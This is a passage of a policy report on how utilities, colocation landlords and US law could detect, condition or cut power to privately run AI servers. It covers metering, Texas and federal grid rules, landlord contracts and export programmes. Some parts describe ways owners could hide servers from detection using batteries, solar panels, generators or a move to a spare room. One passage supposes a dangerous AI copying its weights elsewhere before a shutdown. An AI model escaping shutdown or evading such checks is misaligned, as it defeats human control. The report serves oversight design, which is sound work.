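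By October 2025, China's share of Bitcoin mining was 14%, the third highest in the world. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and spare data-centre capacity in provinces such as Xinjiang. These reports do not show how much of the power was stolen or subsidised. They also do not show that utilities failed to notice the miners, since local authorities may have tolerated customers who used surplus electricity.

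A private AI owner has much less reason to steal power. At 15 cents per kWh, running an eight-chip server all year would use about $13,000 of electricity, far less than the hundreds of thousands of dollars the hardware costs. If the owner paid the bill, there would be no gap between supply and metered consumption, which was the main clue in Malaysia. The owner would usually be doing nothing illegal, and high consumption alone would give the authorities little reason to investigate.

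### Ten thousand alerts

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a utility has one million customers, 100 of whom have hidden AI servers. If its software detects 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 95 customers correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

| | Customers | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| With a hidden server | 100 | 95 |
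| Without one | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. An inspection team visiting ten premises each working day would take about four years to check every alert. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The assumed accuracy is also optimistic, because nobody has shown that interval readings can identify AI servers with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

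A larger share of alerts would be correct if the utility searched a smaller group in which hidden machines were more common. If the same software examined 5,000 homes in one district and 100 of them had hidden servers, it would produce 95 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Kuwait's campaign was closer to this case because it focused on an area with many miners and very high consumption. To narrow a search for AI servers this way, a utility would need other information, such as sales records or a tip from investigators.

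### Solar panels, batteries and shared buildings

An owner can generate some of the electricity on site, where the utility's meter doesn't measure it directly. In a sunny place, about 60 kW of solar panels would produce as much energy in a year as a 10 kW server uses. The server would still draw from the grid at night unless the owner had a battery, which would need to store about 150 kWh to cover 15 hours of darkness. The utility would usually know about panels connected to its grid, but not how much of their output went to a server. A generator could power the server without the grid, but its noise and fuel deliveries might attract attention.

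Batteries can also hide the short-term pattern of training. If a battery discharged whenever the chips drew more power and recharged when they drew less, an outside meter would record a flat load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest adding a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. This could work at a data centre under an inspection agreement, but an ordinary utility can't insist on a meter inside a customer's server room.

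In a shared building, even an accurate meter may reveal little about one tenant. A 10 kW server accounts for 0.2% of the load in a colocation building drawing 5 MW. Vercellino and colleagues note that colocation operators often have limited information on how much power individual racks or servers use. An office landlord who includes electricity in the rent may have no separate readings for each tenant.

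### Size, timing and use

A meter shows roughly how large an installation is and when it is operating, but not which model it runs, who is using it or why. A company rendering a film overnight could produce much the same load profile as a criminal using an AI model to attack other computers.

Total energy use doesn't reveal the amount of AI work either, because newer chips do more calculations per kWh and the owner may use some of the electricity for other computing. Kimpson and colleagues consider energy totals only a weak limit on the amount of computation when an owner is trying to hide it.

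Meter data could still help officials check what an owner has told them, subject to privacy law. If a chip register listed one eight-chip server at a small office that steadily drew 120 kW, officials would have good reason to ask what else was running there. A low reading would prove much less, because the server could be idle, powered by a generator or in another building.

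## Can a utility refuse, cut or condition power for AI?

A utility can switch off a server's electricity even if it can't tell what the server is computing. But in most places the law requires utilities to serve anyone who pays and meets their technical rules. Governments have made exceptions to this duty for large data centres, cryptocurrency miners and, in Los Angeles, people who held parties during the pandemic. The rules for data centres mostly aim to keep the grid reliable, share its costs fairly or save energy, and an order issued for those reasons can leave an AI system running.

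### The duty to serve

An electric utility is usually the only company with wires in its area, so a customer it turns away has no other grid to connect to. In return for this monopoly, US states generally require the utility to serve everyone there under its tariff, a published list of prices and conditions that the state regulator approves. The utility must also avoid "undue" discrimination. It can charge a factory and a home different rates because they cost different amounts to serve, but a bakery and an AI company with the same demand and the same kind of connection should get the same terms.

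The utility can disconnect a customer only on grounds set out in its tariff or the state's rules. Typical grounds are unpaid bills, dangerous wiring, meter tampering and refusing staff access to the meter. The utility normally has to give notice, except when there is immediate danger, and the customer can complain to the regulator. Malaysia's utility had ordinary grounds to cut off illegal miners because they had bypassed their meters, but a utility has no such grounds against the owner of a private rack who pays the bill.

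Courts have been wary of letting utilities police their customers. In *People v. Brophy* (1942), a California appeals court held that a telephone company couldn't refuse service just because it believed the customer would send information that helped others break the law. The court compared this to a railway refusing to carry passengers it suspected of travelling to commit a crime. The argument seems at least as strong for electricity, which powers a building's lights and lifts as well as its servers.

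A utility is also badly placed to make the judgement. Its meter doesn't show which model a customer runs, its staff don't review software, and no legal standard defines which uses of AI justify cutting off a customer's power. A utility that guessed wrong could face a complaint to the regulator and perhaps a claim for the customer's losses.

Regulators have more freedom to set conditions on power when their reason concerns the grid. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved special terms for new data centres above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio. These data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The regulator could justify treating them separately because other customers might otherwise have to pay for unused power lines. A condition about the safety of a customer's software has no such connection to the cost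 of supply, so a regulator would probably need new authority from the legislature to impose one.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone furthest in giving electricity authorities control over data centres. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, sets standards for customers that request a new or larger connection of more than 75 MW at a single site. About 7,500 eight-chip AI servers would draw 75 MW, at 10 kW each. The state regulator can lower the threshold if necessary.

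The law doesn't require these customers to tell the utility what they will compute, but they must disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, which helps planners spot projects that may never go ahead. They must also show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and describe any backup generators that could meet half or more of their demand.

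In a power shortage, the grid operator, ERCOT, can have the utility order these customers to start their backup generators or reduce their consumption. ERCOT must first use its other available services, with one technical exception. A separate provision covers most customers that connected directly to the high-voltage grid after 2025, whatever their size. Their utilities must have the equipment and procedures to curtail them when ERCOT orders emergency power cuts.

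According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), ERCOT expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 GW in 2024, and the bill's sponsors wanted to manage that growth "to prevent reliability risks". A House committee's analysis adds that, to protect homes, large customers should share the burden of power cuts.

The order is meant to relieve the grid, so a data centre can choose between generators and curtailment, which give the same relief. But if it switches to generators, its computers keep working, so the order would not stop a dangerous AI system.

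Crusoe, a data-centre developer, partnered with Google to propose a 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm. The project was the first case under the law's rules for data centres that share a connection with an existing power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that in July 2026 the regulator approved it on condition that it could disconnect completely from the grid, without compensation, within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. Utility Dive reports that disconnecting could include opening a physical circuit breaker.

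The developers objected that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The regulator replied, in effect, that they had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection, but it agreed that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. The owners must apply for a review of the conditions after three to five years.

The order is a clear precedent for requiring an AI data centre to accept a rapid cut-off. But the wider site also includes 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines, still under construction, and ERCOT could not switch these off by disconnecting the site. White & Case suggests that 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to build more storage and self-contained power systems, which would make future data centres less dependent on the grid.

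### The federal proceeding

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States regulate retail sales and utilities' duty to serve. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers that use more than 20 MW.

In June 2026 FERC sent separate orders to six regional grid operators rather than writing a national rule. The six together serve nearly two-thirds of US demand, and each had 60 days to defend its existing terms or propose changes. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, suggest that separate orders would stand up better to legal challenges from states.

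One order went to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposed to define a large load as a new business customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. Concerned about reliability and affordability, FERC found that PJM's tariff appeared unfair because it lacked rules for such customers, including rules for studying their requests, sharing the cost of grid upgrades and serving those willing to use less power when the grid is strained.

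PJM had also planned to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that the curtailment provision intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). If a rule about generation can fail on those grounds, a grid operator would have even more trouble defending a rule about AI models.

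The grid operators have since filed new proposals with FERC. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review. Other proposals cover flexible demand and cost transparency.

### Who has to report their energy use?

The European Union requires reports from much smaller sites. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report each year on their energy and water use, waste heat and renewable power, among other things. That threshold equals about 50 eight-chip servers or four full 72-chip racks. The reports are meant to measure and improve efficiency. Operators don't have to report which models they run, and a private rack in a colocation building is counted only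 as part of the building's total.

In the United States, an attempt to collect similar data from cryptocurrency miners failed within weeks. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, announced a mandatory survey of where 82 mining companies operated and how much electricity they used. The White House budget office had approved the survey under an emergency procedure that skips the usual public comment. The EIA argued that a rising Bitcoin price would encourage more mining just as cold weather was straining the grid.

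Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in February. A federal judge in Texas halted the survey the next day. In a settlement, the EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to invite public comment before any new survey. The dispute was about the emergency procedure, and the court never decided whether the EIA could demand the same information after proper notice. In 2026 the EIA began pilot studies of data centres' energy use in a few areas, including Texas and northern Virginia.

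Texas can put more pressure on companies that don't answer its questions, because they need its permission to connect to the grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting for a connection, complaining that some had ignored an earlier survey of their power and water use. The audited data centres must now disclose their owners and controlling interests, funding sources, and plans for power and water.

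Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that projects could be denied grid access if they fail to provide the information. White & Case notes that the governor's letter does not itself change policy, so a refusal would presumably have to rest on existing law.

The audit covers about 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centres, with a combined future demand of 200 GW, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). In August, ERCOT was aiming to finish the audit by December, with new data-centre connections on hold in the meantime, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

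The ownership questions resemble the checks a chip register would need. They show that a government can use a grid connection to find out who controls a very large site. But the state can also ease its demands when it wants investment. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September the regulator dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and extended deadlines for projects.

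### Rewarding one kind of computing and refusing another

Some governments already treat electricity customers differently according to the computing they do or the chips they use. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those using foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, didn't qualify. The aim was to help China's chip industry.

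The subsidy was large enough to make Chinese chips cheaper to run than Nvidia's H20. They reportedly needed 30% to 50% more electricity to produce the same output, but at half the price per kWh, that electricity would cost 25% to 35% less. Officials could apply the policy by checking which chips a data centre had installed, without knowing how it used them. A similar discount could reward owners who bought chips with built-in safeguards, though electricity is a small part of the cost of a private rack.

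The Canadian province of British Columbia has directly restricted one use of computing. In December 2022 its government told the provincial regulator to suspend, for 18 months, BC Hydro's duty to connect new cryptocurrency miners. Miners had asked the public utility for about 1,400 MW, and the government wanted to save that power for uses that created more jobs or replaced fossil fuels. Conifex, a timber company that planned to host miners, argued that the pause was unduly discriminatory, but lost in the province's Supreme Court in 2024 and its Court of Appeal in 2025.

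In October 2025 the province said it would make the ban permanent and require AI projects and other data centres to compete for limited amounts of power. A government with the necessary legal powers can therefore lift the duty to serve for one kind of computing. This is easier to do for new connections than for existing ones, because applicants have to explain a project before they get any power. An office that already has a spare 10 kW wouldn't need to apply.

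### Cutting off people who break the law

In August 2020 Los Angeles mayor Eric Garcetti authorised the city to cut off electricity and water at properties that repeatedly held large gatherings in breach of pandemic rules. Police would confirm the breach and give notice, then ask the city-owned utility to disconnect the property within 48 hours. The city soon disconnected a house in the Hollywood Hills whose tenants had kept holding parties despite warnings. Police could see the parties for themselves, which made a breach much easier to prove than misuse of a server would be.

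US federal law has a more formal procedure for illegal gambling. Under 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), part of the Wire Act of 1961, a law-enforcement agency can notify a telephone carrier in writing that a customer is using its lines to send or receive illegal gambling information. The carrier must then give the customer reasonable notice and end the service. The carrier doesn't have to investigate and isn't liable for complying.

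The table compares who made each decision, on what evidence, and what the affected customer could do about it.

| Measure | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas emergency curtailment | Grid operator, under the regulator's rules | A power shortage | Later review of a site's conditions, in the Crusoe case |
| Chinese electricity discounts | Local governments | Make of chip | None reported; others pay the normal price |
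| British Columbia's pause on mining | Provincial government | Amount of power miners requested | Courts, where Conifex lost twice |
| Los Angeles party houses | Mayor | Police reports of repeated gatherings | No court hearing required before disconnection |
| Telephone service for gambling | Law-enforcement agency | The agency's written notice | A court, or a state or local tribunal or agency |

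A law for dangerous AI could follow the gambling model, with a public agency making the decision and the utility carrying it out. The law would need to define the prohibited use, set how much evidence the agency must have and protect a utility that obeys. Customers would also need a quick way to challenge a mistake. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), California's Supreme Court rejected a rule that let police have a telephone line cut off on their word alone. The court required police to persuade an impartial tribunal first, and the customer to be given a prompt hearing afterwards.

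An attack by an AI system might leave no time for a full hearing, but a judge could approve an order within hours on the agency's evidence, as judges do with urgent search warrants. The owner could then contest the order within a few days.

### Disconnection in an emergency

Once investigators know where a dangerous system is running, a utility can act quickly. It can cut power remotely through the meters at many homes and small businesses, but larger sites may need a crew or a substation operator. Cutting power to a very large data centre needs more care, because the sudden loss of a huge customer can disturb the grid. In July 2026 Texas adopted standards meant to keep data centres online and so avoid cascading power cuts (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

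Advance notice of a power cut is reasonable in a shortage, but it could give an AI system that was trying to spread time to copy itself elsewhere. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights would take about 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A system of that size that learned of the cut-off could therefore finish copying itself within the 30 minutes that Texas gives data centres to disconnect.

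Backup power is a more common problem. Data centres usually have batteries that take over at once and generators that can run for a day or more. A small owner can buy the same protection. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 to 80 litres a day to power a 10 kW server, so a 1,000-litre tank would last almost two weeks. Officials would have to enter the building or have authority over the generator too to be sure of stopping the server.

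They could also have the site's internet connection cut. The server would then have trouble attacking other computers even if it still had power, unless the owner had a mobile or satellite link. The gambling law is a closer precedent for this step, since it already applies to communications companies.

A utility that controlled only the main supply to a shared building would have to cut off every tenant to stop one server. If the server were in a hospital, this could endanger patients. Someone inside the building could switch off only the cabinet containing the server, if they knew which one it was.

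## What could colocation providers check?

Colocation providers can switch off one tenant's cabinet without cutting power to the rest of the building, and their staff control the doors that every server passes through. Under existing contracts, though, they know very little about what their tenants' machines are doing. They could do most of the physical checks that a chip register or an export licence would need, but those checks would reveal little about the models a tenant runs, and a tenant who disliked the checks could leave.

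### Who owns the server and who holds the key?

A colocation customer installs its servers in a cabinet and may rent a cage, a mesh-walled area that can hold many cabinets. Equinix, one of the largest colocation providers, has a standard contract for US state and local governments and educational institutions. Companies may negotiate different terms, but the contract shows how the provider and customer usually divide the work.

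An Equinix customer owns its equipment and has a licence to use the space, not a lease. The customer decides who may visit, and those visitors can come at any hour. Equinix screens them with guards, cameras, card readers and biometric scanners, and a private cage or secure cabinet has a further lock.

Equinix's staff can unpack, label and list servers and connect cables when a customer asks, but they get no access to the customer's data. HPE's *Service Description* describes a similar service, in which technicians can press buttons, read displays and turn machines on or off. A technician could therefore restart a server running Kimi K3 without being able to log in to it.

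Under the contract, Equinix does not monitor customers' equipment or the cables between customers. Even if it did, encryption would normally hide the content of the traffic.

The landlord knows more about a tenant's electricity use. Colocation providers may charge for the capacity of a circuit or for the power a tenant uses, and Equinix's *IBX Policies* include a method for calculating metered power. If a cabinet has its own meter and holds only one AI server, the meter measures only that server's power. A landlord could also install faster sensors to distinguish training from inference, but the most accurate ones clamp onto cables inside the tenant's server.

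### What the landlords' rules forbid

Two of the largest providers' policies, Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) and Digital Realty's *Acceptable Use Policy*, ban hacking, malicious software and other illegal activity but do not mention AI models. A tenant who used a model to break into another company's computers would breach both policies, but a tenant who removed a model's safeguards and used it only in private might not breach either.

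Equinix has more room to act because it also bans activity that "in Equinix's sole opinion" is likely to harm its business or reputation. Digital Realty specifically lists breaches of US or EU export controls, but that list concerns information that tenants store or send, so it may not cover a smuggled server in a tenant's cabinet.

Both companies reserve the right to investigate suspected violations, reveal a customer's identity to the authorities, and suspend or terminate service. Neither accepts a duty to monitor. In practice, a landlord would probably learn of misuse from a victim or the police.

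### Which checks would be new?

The table compares existing practice, mainly under Equinix's terms, with what a government might add.

| Check | Already in place | New duty |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the tenant | A contract, billing details and a list of authorised visitors | Identify the tenant's beneficial owners and, if it rents out chips, its customers |
| Record serial numbers | Staff can list equipment if the customer asks | List every AI server at delivery |
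| Check export documents | No such check in the standard contract | Compare the hardware with its licence or customs papers |
| Notice removal | Cameras and controlled exits | Match departing servers to the list and report any that are missing |
| Admit inspectors | Independent audits of the building; disclosure required by law | Let officials inspect a tenant's cage |
| Suspend service | Unpaid bills, hazards and breaches of the landlord's rules | Obey an official order about dangerous AI use |

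Verifying the tenant may not identify who is using the servers. Equinix allows a reseller to handle a tenant's bills, and a tenant can let someone else use its space if Equinix consents. Equinix could conveniently check the new occupant at that point, provided the tenant asks for consent.

Recording serial numbers would be a small change, because staff already unpack and list equipment for customers who pay for the service. They could read each server's serial number from its case and send it to the manufacturer, which knows which chips it installed. But labels can be false, as in the Hao Global case, so the landlord would need signed replies from the chips to be sure which ones are there. Getting those replies would require the tenant's help.

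Some landlords already require equipment tests at installation. Switch, a US data-centre company, has customers test their machines on ordinary building power before connecting them to its main supply. The landlord's staff could record serial numbers at the same time.

Checking export documents would take more expertise. A clerk could confirm that a licence names the right company, address and number of servers, but might not recognise a forgery or know whether the shipment needed a licence. BIS could help by letting landlords look up licence numbers online.

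A colocation provider can more easily notice a tenant removing a whole server than a few chips. An eight-chip server weighs well over 100 kg, so the tenant would normally need a trolley and a loading dock to move it. A technician could carry a few chips out in a bag and leave a server that looks complete from the front. Regular location checks or an occasional look inside the case could catch this.

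Nvidia's staff or government inspectors can already visit a cage with the tenant's consent, since authorised visitors may bring guests. A surprise inspection would need some other legal basis. Equinix's contract lets it disclose confidential information when a law, court or government body requires it. A landlord that volunteered a tenant's equipment list without such a requirement could breach its duty of confidentiality.

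Colocation providers can already suspend service. Equinix can suspend a customer that still hasn't paid ten days after a notice, and can stop the customer from removing its equipment. If a customer's machine creates a fire hazard or disrupts other customers, the customer has at most an hour to stop the problem, offer an acceptable plan or let Equinix deal with it. After that, Equinix may suspend service. A contract could include a similar clause, with a shorter deadline, for an AI system that is attacking other computers.

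Cutting off a cabinet can also be more reliable than cutting off a building, because landlords control the backup generators as well as the main supply. Switch forbids customers from adding their own battery backup to its power system. Many cabinets have two separate circuits, so staff would have to switch off both. They could instead disconnect the network cables and leave the server running, which might preserve evidence in its memory.

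### The validated end-user programme

BIS has already designed a programme that combines many of these checks. In October 2024 it extended its validated end-user scheme to data centres. The scheme lets approved foreign companies receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), covered sites in countries where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

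An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this, and disclose its dealings with companies on US blacklists. It also had to describe its physical security, cybersecurity, network and staff access, and provide a plan showing how much computing power different uses required. The government of the host country had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology.

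Approved data centres had to accept on-site reviews and report to BIS every six months. The reports would include, as appropriate:

- the current inventory of chips and other items received under the programme
- when they arrived and who received them
- how the data centre was using its computing power
- its current customers and what each was using

BIS could add further conditions, such as a limit on the computing power available to certain countries or companies. It could also suspend or revoke an approval.

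These terms cover many questions that an ordinary landlord can't answer, because the applicant controls the chips and knows who rents them. They fit colocation less well, because the Federal Register text allowed an approved company to use the chips only at its "own facility". The older scheme for other industries also allowed facilities over which the company could show effective control, but BIS left that wording out of the data-centre version. A neocloud in a rented cage would therefore have needed BIS to confirm that the cage counted as its own facility.

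The programme was also small by design. BIS expected about ten applications, and several government departments would review each one. Such a review is manageable for large data centres, but hardly for thousands of offices with one server each.

The 2024 conditions may no longer apply in full. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule updated the programme in January 2025. BIS repealed most of that rule in November 2026. A data centre that wanted to use the programme now would have to check which version, if any, is still in force. Parts of the approach continue in the licence conditions for H200 sales to China, which also rely on recipients to vet their own customers.

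### Does the remote-access rule cover landlords?

The November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed at data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies. In a colocation building, the provider is the tenant that rents out its chips, so an ordinary landlord seems to fall outside the rule's main licensing duty. A landlord that also rents out its own chips is in the same position as a neocloud.

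Shared buildings could complicate this division. Suppose two unrelated neoclouds rent cages in the same Malaysian building, and each supplies 7 million TPP to Chinese companies. Neither alone exceeds the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, but together they supply 14 million. If BIS counted the whole building as one data centre, each neocloud would need to know about the other's customers. The landlord deals with both, but would not normally know how much either supplies to Chinese companies.

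A landlord can also become a chip seller. If a former tenant abandons its equipment, Equinix may sell it after 30 days' written notice. A landlord outside the United States that sold AI servers this way would have to check the buyer under the same export rules as any other reseller.

There is no clear public example, in the best-known smuggling investigations, of diverted chips in the building of a colocation landlord who was unaware of them. The closest is Nvidia's failed check of Megaspeed's equipment at a site in Malaysia, but that dispute concerned Megaspeed and the authorities, and no separate landlord is known to have been involved. The case for landlord checks therefore rests on what landlords' contracts and buildings make possible, and there is no record yet of how well such checks would work against smugglers.

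### What if the landlord knows?

A landlord that learns of misuse might worry that it will be liable if it does nothing. The US Supreme Court greatly reduced that risk in copyright law on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Sony and other music companies cited more than 163,000 infringement notices to argue that Cox, an internet provider, had knowingly kept repeat offenders as customers to protect its revenue. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* recounts their complaint that Cox did cut off customers who failed to pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

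The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider must intend customers to use its service for infringement, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this intent can be shown only if the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

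Electricity and floor space have many lawful uses, so a colocation provider that knew of a tenant's piracy and kept the cabinet running would probably not be liable under this test. McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* suggests the reasoning may extend to other general-purpose services, such as online marketplaces. The firm also expects courts to give less weight to the argument that a company must enforce its own terms after being told of a violation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but warned that the majority may have narrowed liability too far.

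The decision leaves landlords free to suspend tenants who break their rules, and leaves Congress free to impose duties on landlords. Equinix's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Policy* (2022) already names an agent who receives copyright complaints, and a law on dangerous AI could similarly require landlords to accept official notices.

Knowledge matters much more in export law. US rules forbid anyone to store or service a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. A landlord that discovered smuggled servers in a cabinet could face liability for continuing to house them, even though it never bought or sold a chip. That risk could make a cautious landlord act, but it could also discourage landlords from collecting serial numbers that might reveal a violation. A legal duty to record the numbers, with protection for landlords that promptly report a problem, would reduce the incentive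 to avoid finding out.

BIS has also been reluctant to force sudden shutdowns. In May 2026 it issued guidance on which chip exports needed licences. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* reports that, until further notice, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using, storing or servicing chips they might have received without a required licence.

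### Where would tenants go?

If one landlord introduced strict checks, a tenant could move to another. A law covering every colocation provider in a country would prevent that, but the tenant could still move its servers to its own building or to a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues saw the same problem with cloud companies and concluded that several countries would need to adopt their oversight scheme.

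Moving hardware abroad is harder than moving a cloud account, because the owner has to ship the servers and may need an export licence. Moving them to an office across town involves neither obstacle, and the cost depends mainly on the size of the installation.

An eight-chip server drawing 10 kW gives off as much heat as about seven portable heaters. Ordinary air conditioning might need another 3.3 kW to remove it. At 15 cents per kWh, constant cooling would cost about $4,400 a year, on top of about $13,000 for the server's electricity. The owner would also need suitable wiring and a room where the noise didn't matter. Someone who has already spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the server can afford this.

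A 72-chip rack, by contrast, can draw around 125 kW and normally needs liquid cooling, which few offices have. An owner with several of these racks would need something close to a purpose-built data centre, so landlords could impose more checks before such a tenant had good reason to leave.

The owner would also give up a more reliable power supply. For cabinets with two power circuits, Equinix sets a target of less than 26 seconds of lost power a month, or about five minutes a year, and it aims to keep the air between 18°C and 27°C. Few small offices could match this service, although Equinix's compensation for missing these targets is small, starting at one-thirtieth of the affected cabinet's monthly power charge.

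That reliability matters most to a company whose customers expect an answer at any hour. Someone using a model to search for software flaws can restart the job after a power cut. Strict checks in colocation buildings would therefore tend to keep the tenants who most need reliability. A person who wanted to hide what a single server was doing could move it to a spare room.

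## What legal limits would apply to suppliers acting as overseers?

Tenants would find it harder to escape strict checks if the law imposed the same checks on every landlord and seller. In the United States, that would take a new statute, because officials' existing powers mostly depend on a foreign buyer or a foreign threat. The frontier-AI bills before Congress in December 2026 focus on developers. A new statute would have to respect the limits on government searches and the rights of people who own their machines, and give owners a hearing before or soon after a shutdown.

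### Authority over a domestic sale

Export law gives officials little power over a server that one Ohio company sells to another, because the chips never cross a border. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for the 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers, has a similar gap, because it only lets the president respond to threats that come largely from abroad by controlling transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It might cover a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ohio, but it is unlikely to cover a sale to a local clinic.

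The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In October 2023 President Biden used it to order anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not a foreigner was involved. BIS proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before they became final. The act's main powers are temporary, so a reporting duty based on them would lapse if Congress did not renew them. It is also doubtful that a power to survey industry could support a permanent register of small buyers.

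Congress has ample power to regulate sales of goods, and it has required sales records for goods much cheaper than AI chips. A 2005 law against methamphetamine requires pharmacies that sell pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be made into the drug, to check buyers' identification and keep a logbook of sales for at least two years. Any US business, including a server dealer, must already report the buyer to the government if it receives more than $10,000 in cash for a sale, though few server buyers would pay in cash.

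### What the bills in Congress cover

One earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), did cover chip sellers. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it in December 2024. It would have required sellers of controlled AI chips and computers to record a foreign customer's name, its beneficial owners and where it would use the product, and to report transactions that could threaten national security. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day.

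The bill exempted all sales to "United States persons", which included any company organised under US law and anyone physically in the country. A Chinese company could therefore have avoided the checks by buying through a Delaware subsidiary. A separate clause required the owners of very large data centres to report their names and locations, with no exemption for Americans. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

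In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to have written policies for identifying customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gives the minimum size of a cluster as 10²⁰ operations per second, the same figure as in the Senate bill. An owner would need about 7,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips to reach that threshold, even counting 4-bit operations, the fastest kind.

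The three main bills of late 2026 focus on the companies that develop models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and describes no duty on hardware sellers, landlords or utilities, though a short comparison could omit a minor clause.

| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main duties | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Developers and their independent verifiers |
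| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Government approval before a model's release | Developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards, with official evaluators inside companies | Developers |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how this approach can fail to reach a private rack. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a developer's work on or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer, which can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If a court read that clause broadly, it could even prevent a federal agency from ordering a landlord or utility to cut off the machine.

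An owner who modifies a model might accidentally be covered by rules for frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. A small company that fine-tuned an open-weight model already above that limit could arguably count as a frontier developer, even if its own contribution was small. The heavier duties would not apply to it, because they covered only developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

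The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating hardware in a clause on the pace of AI progress. According to Hashim and colleagues, a government institute could make developers limit the "inputs" to frontier models, which might include chips. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as setting requirements for frontier labs, with "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models.

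A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would not stop downloaded copies.

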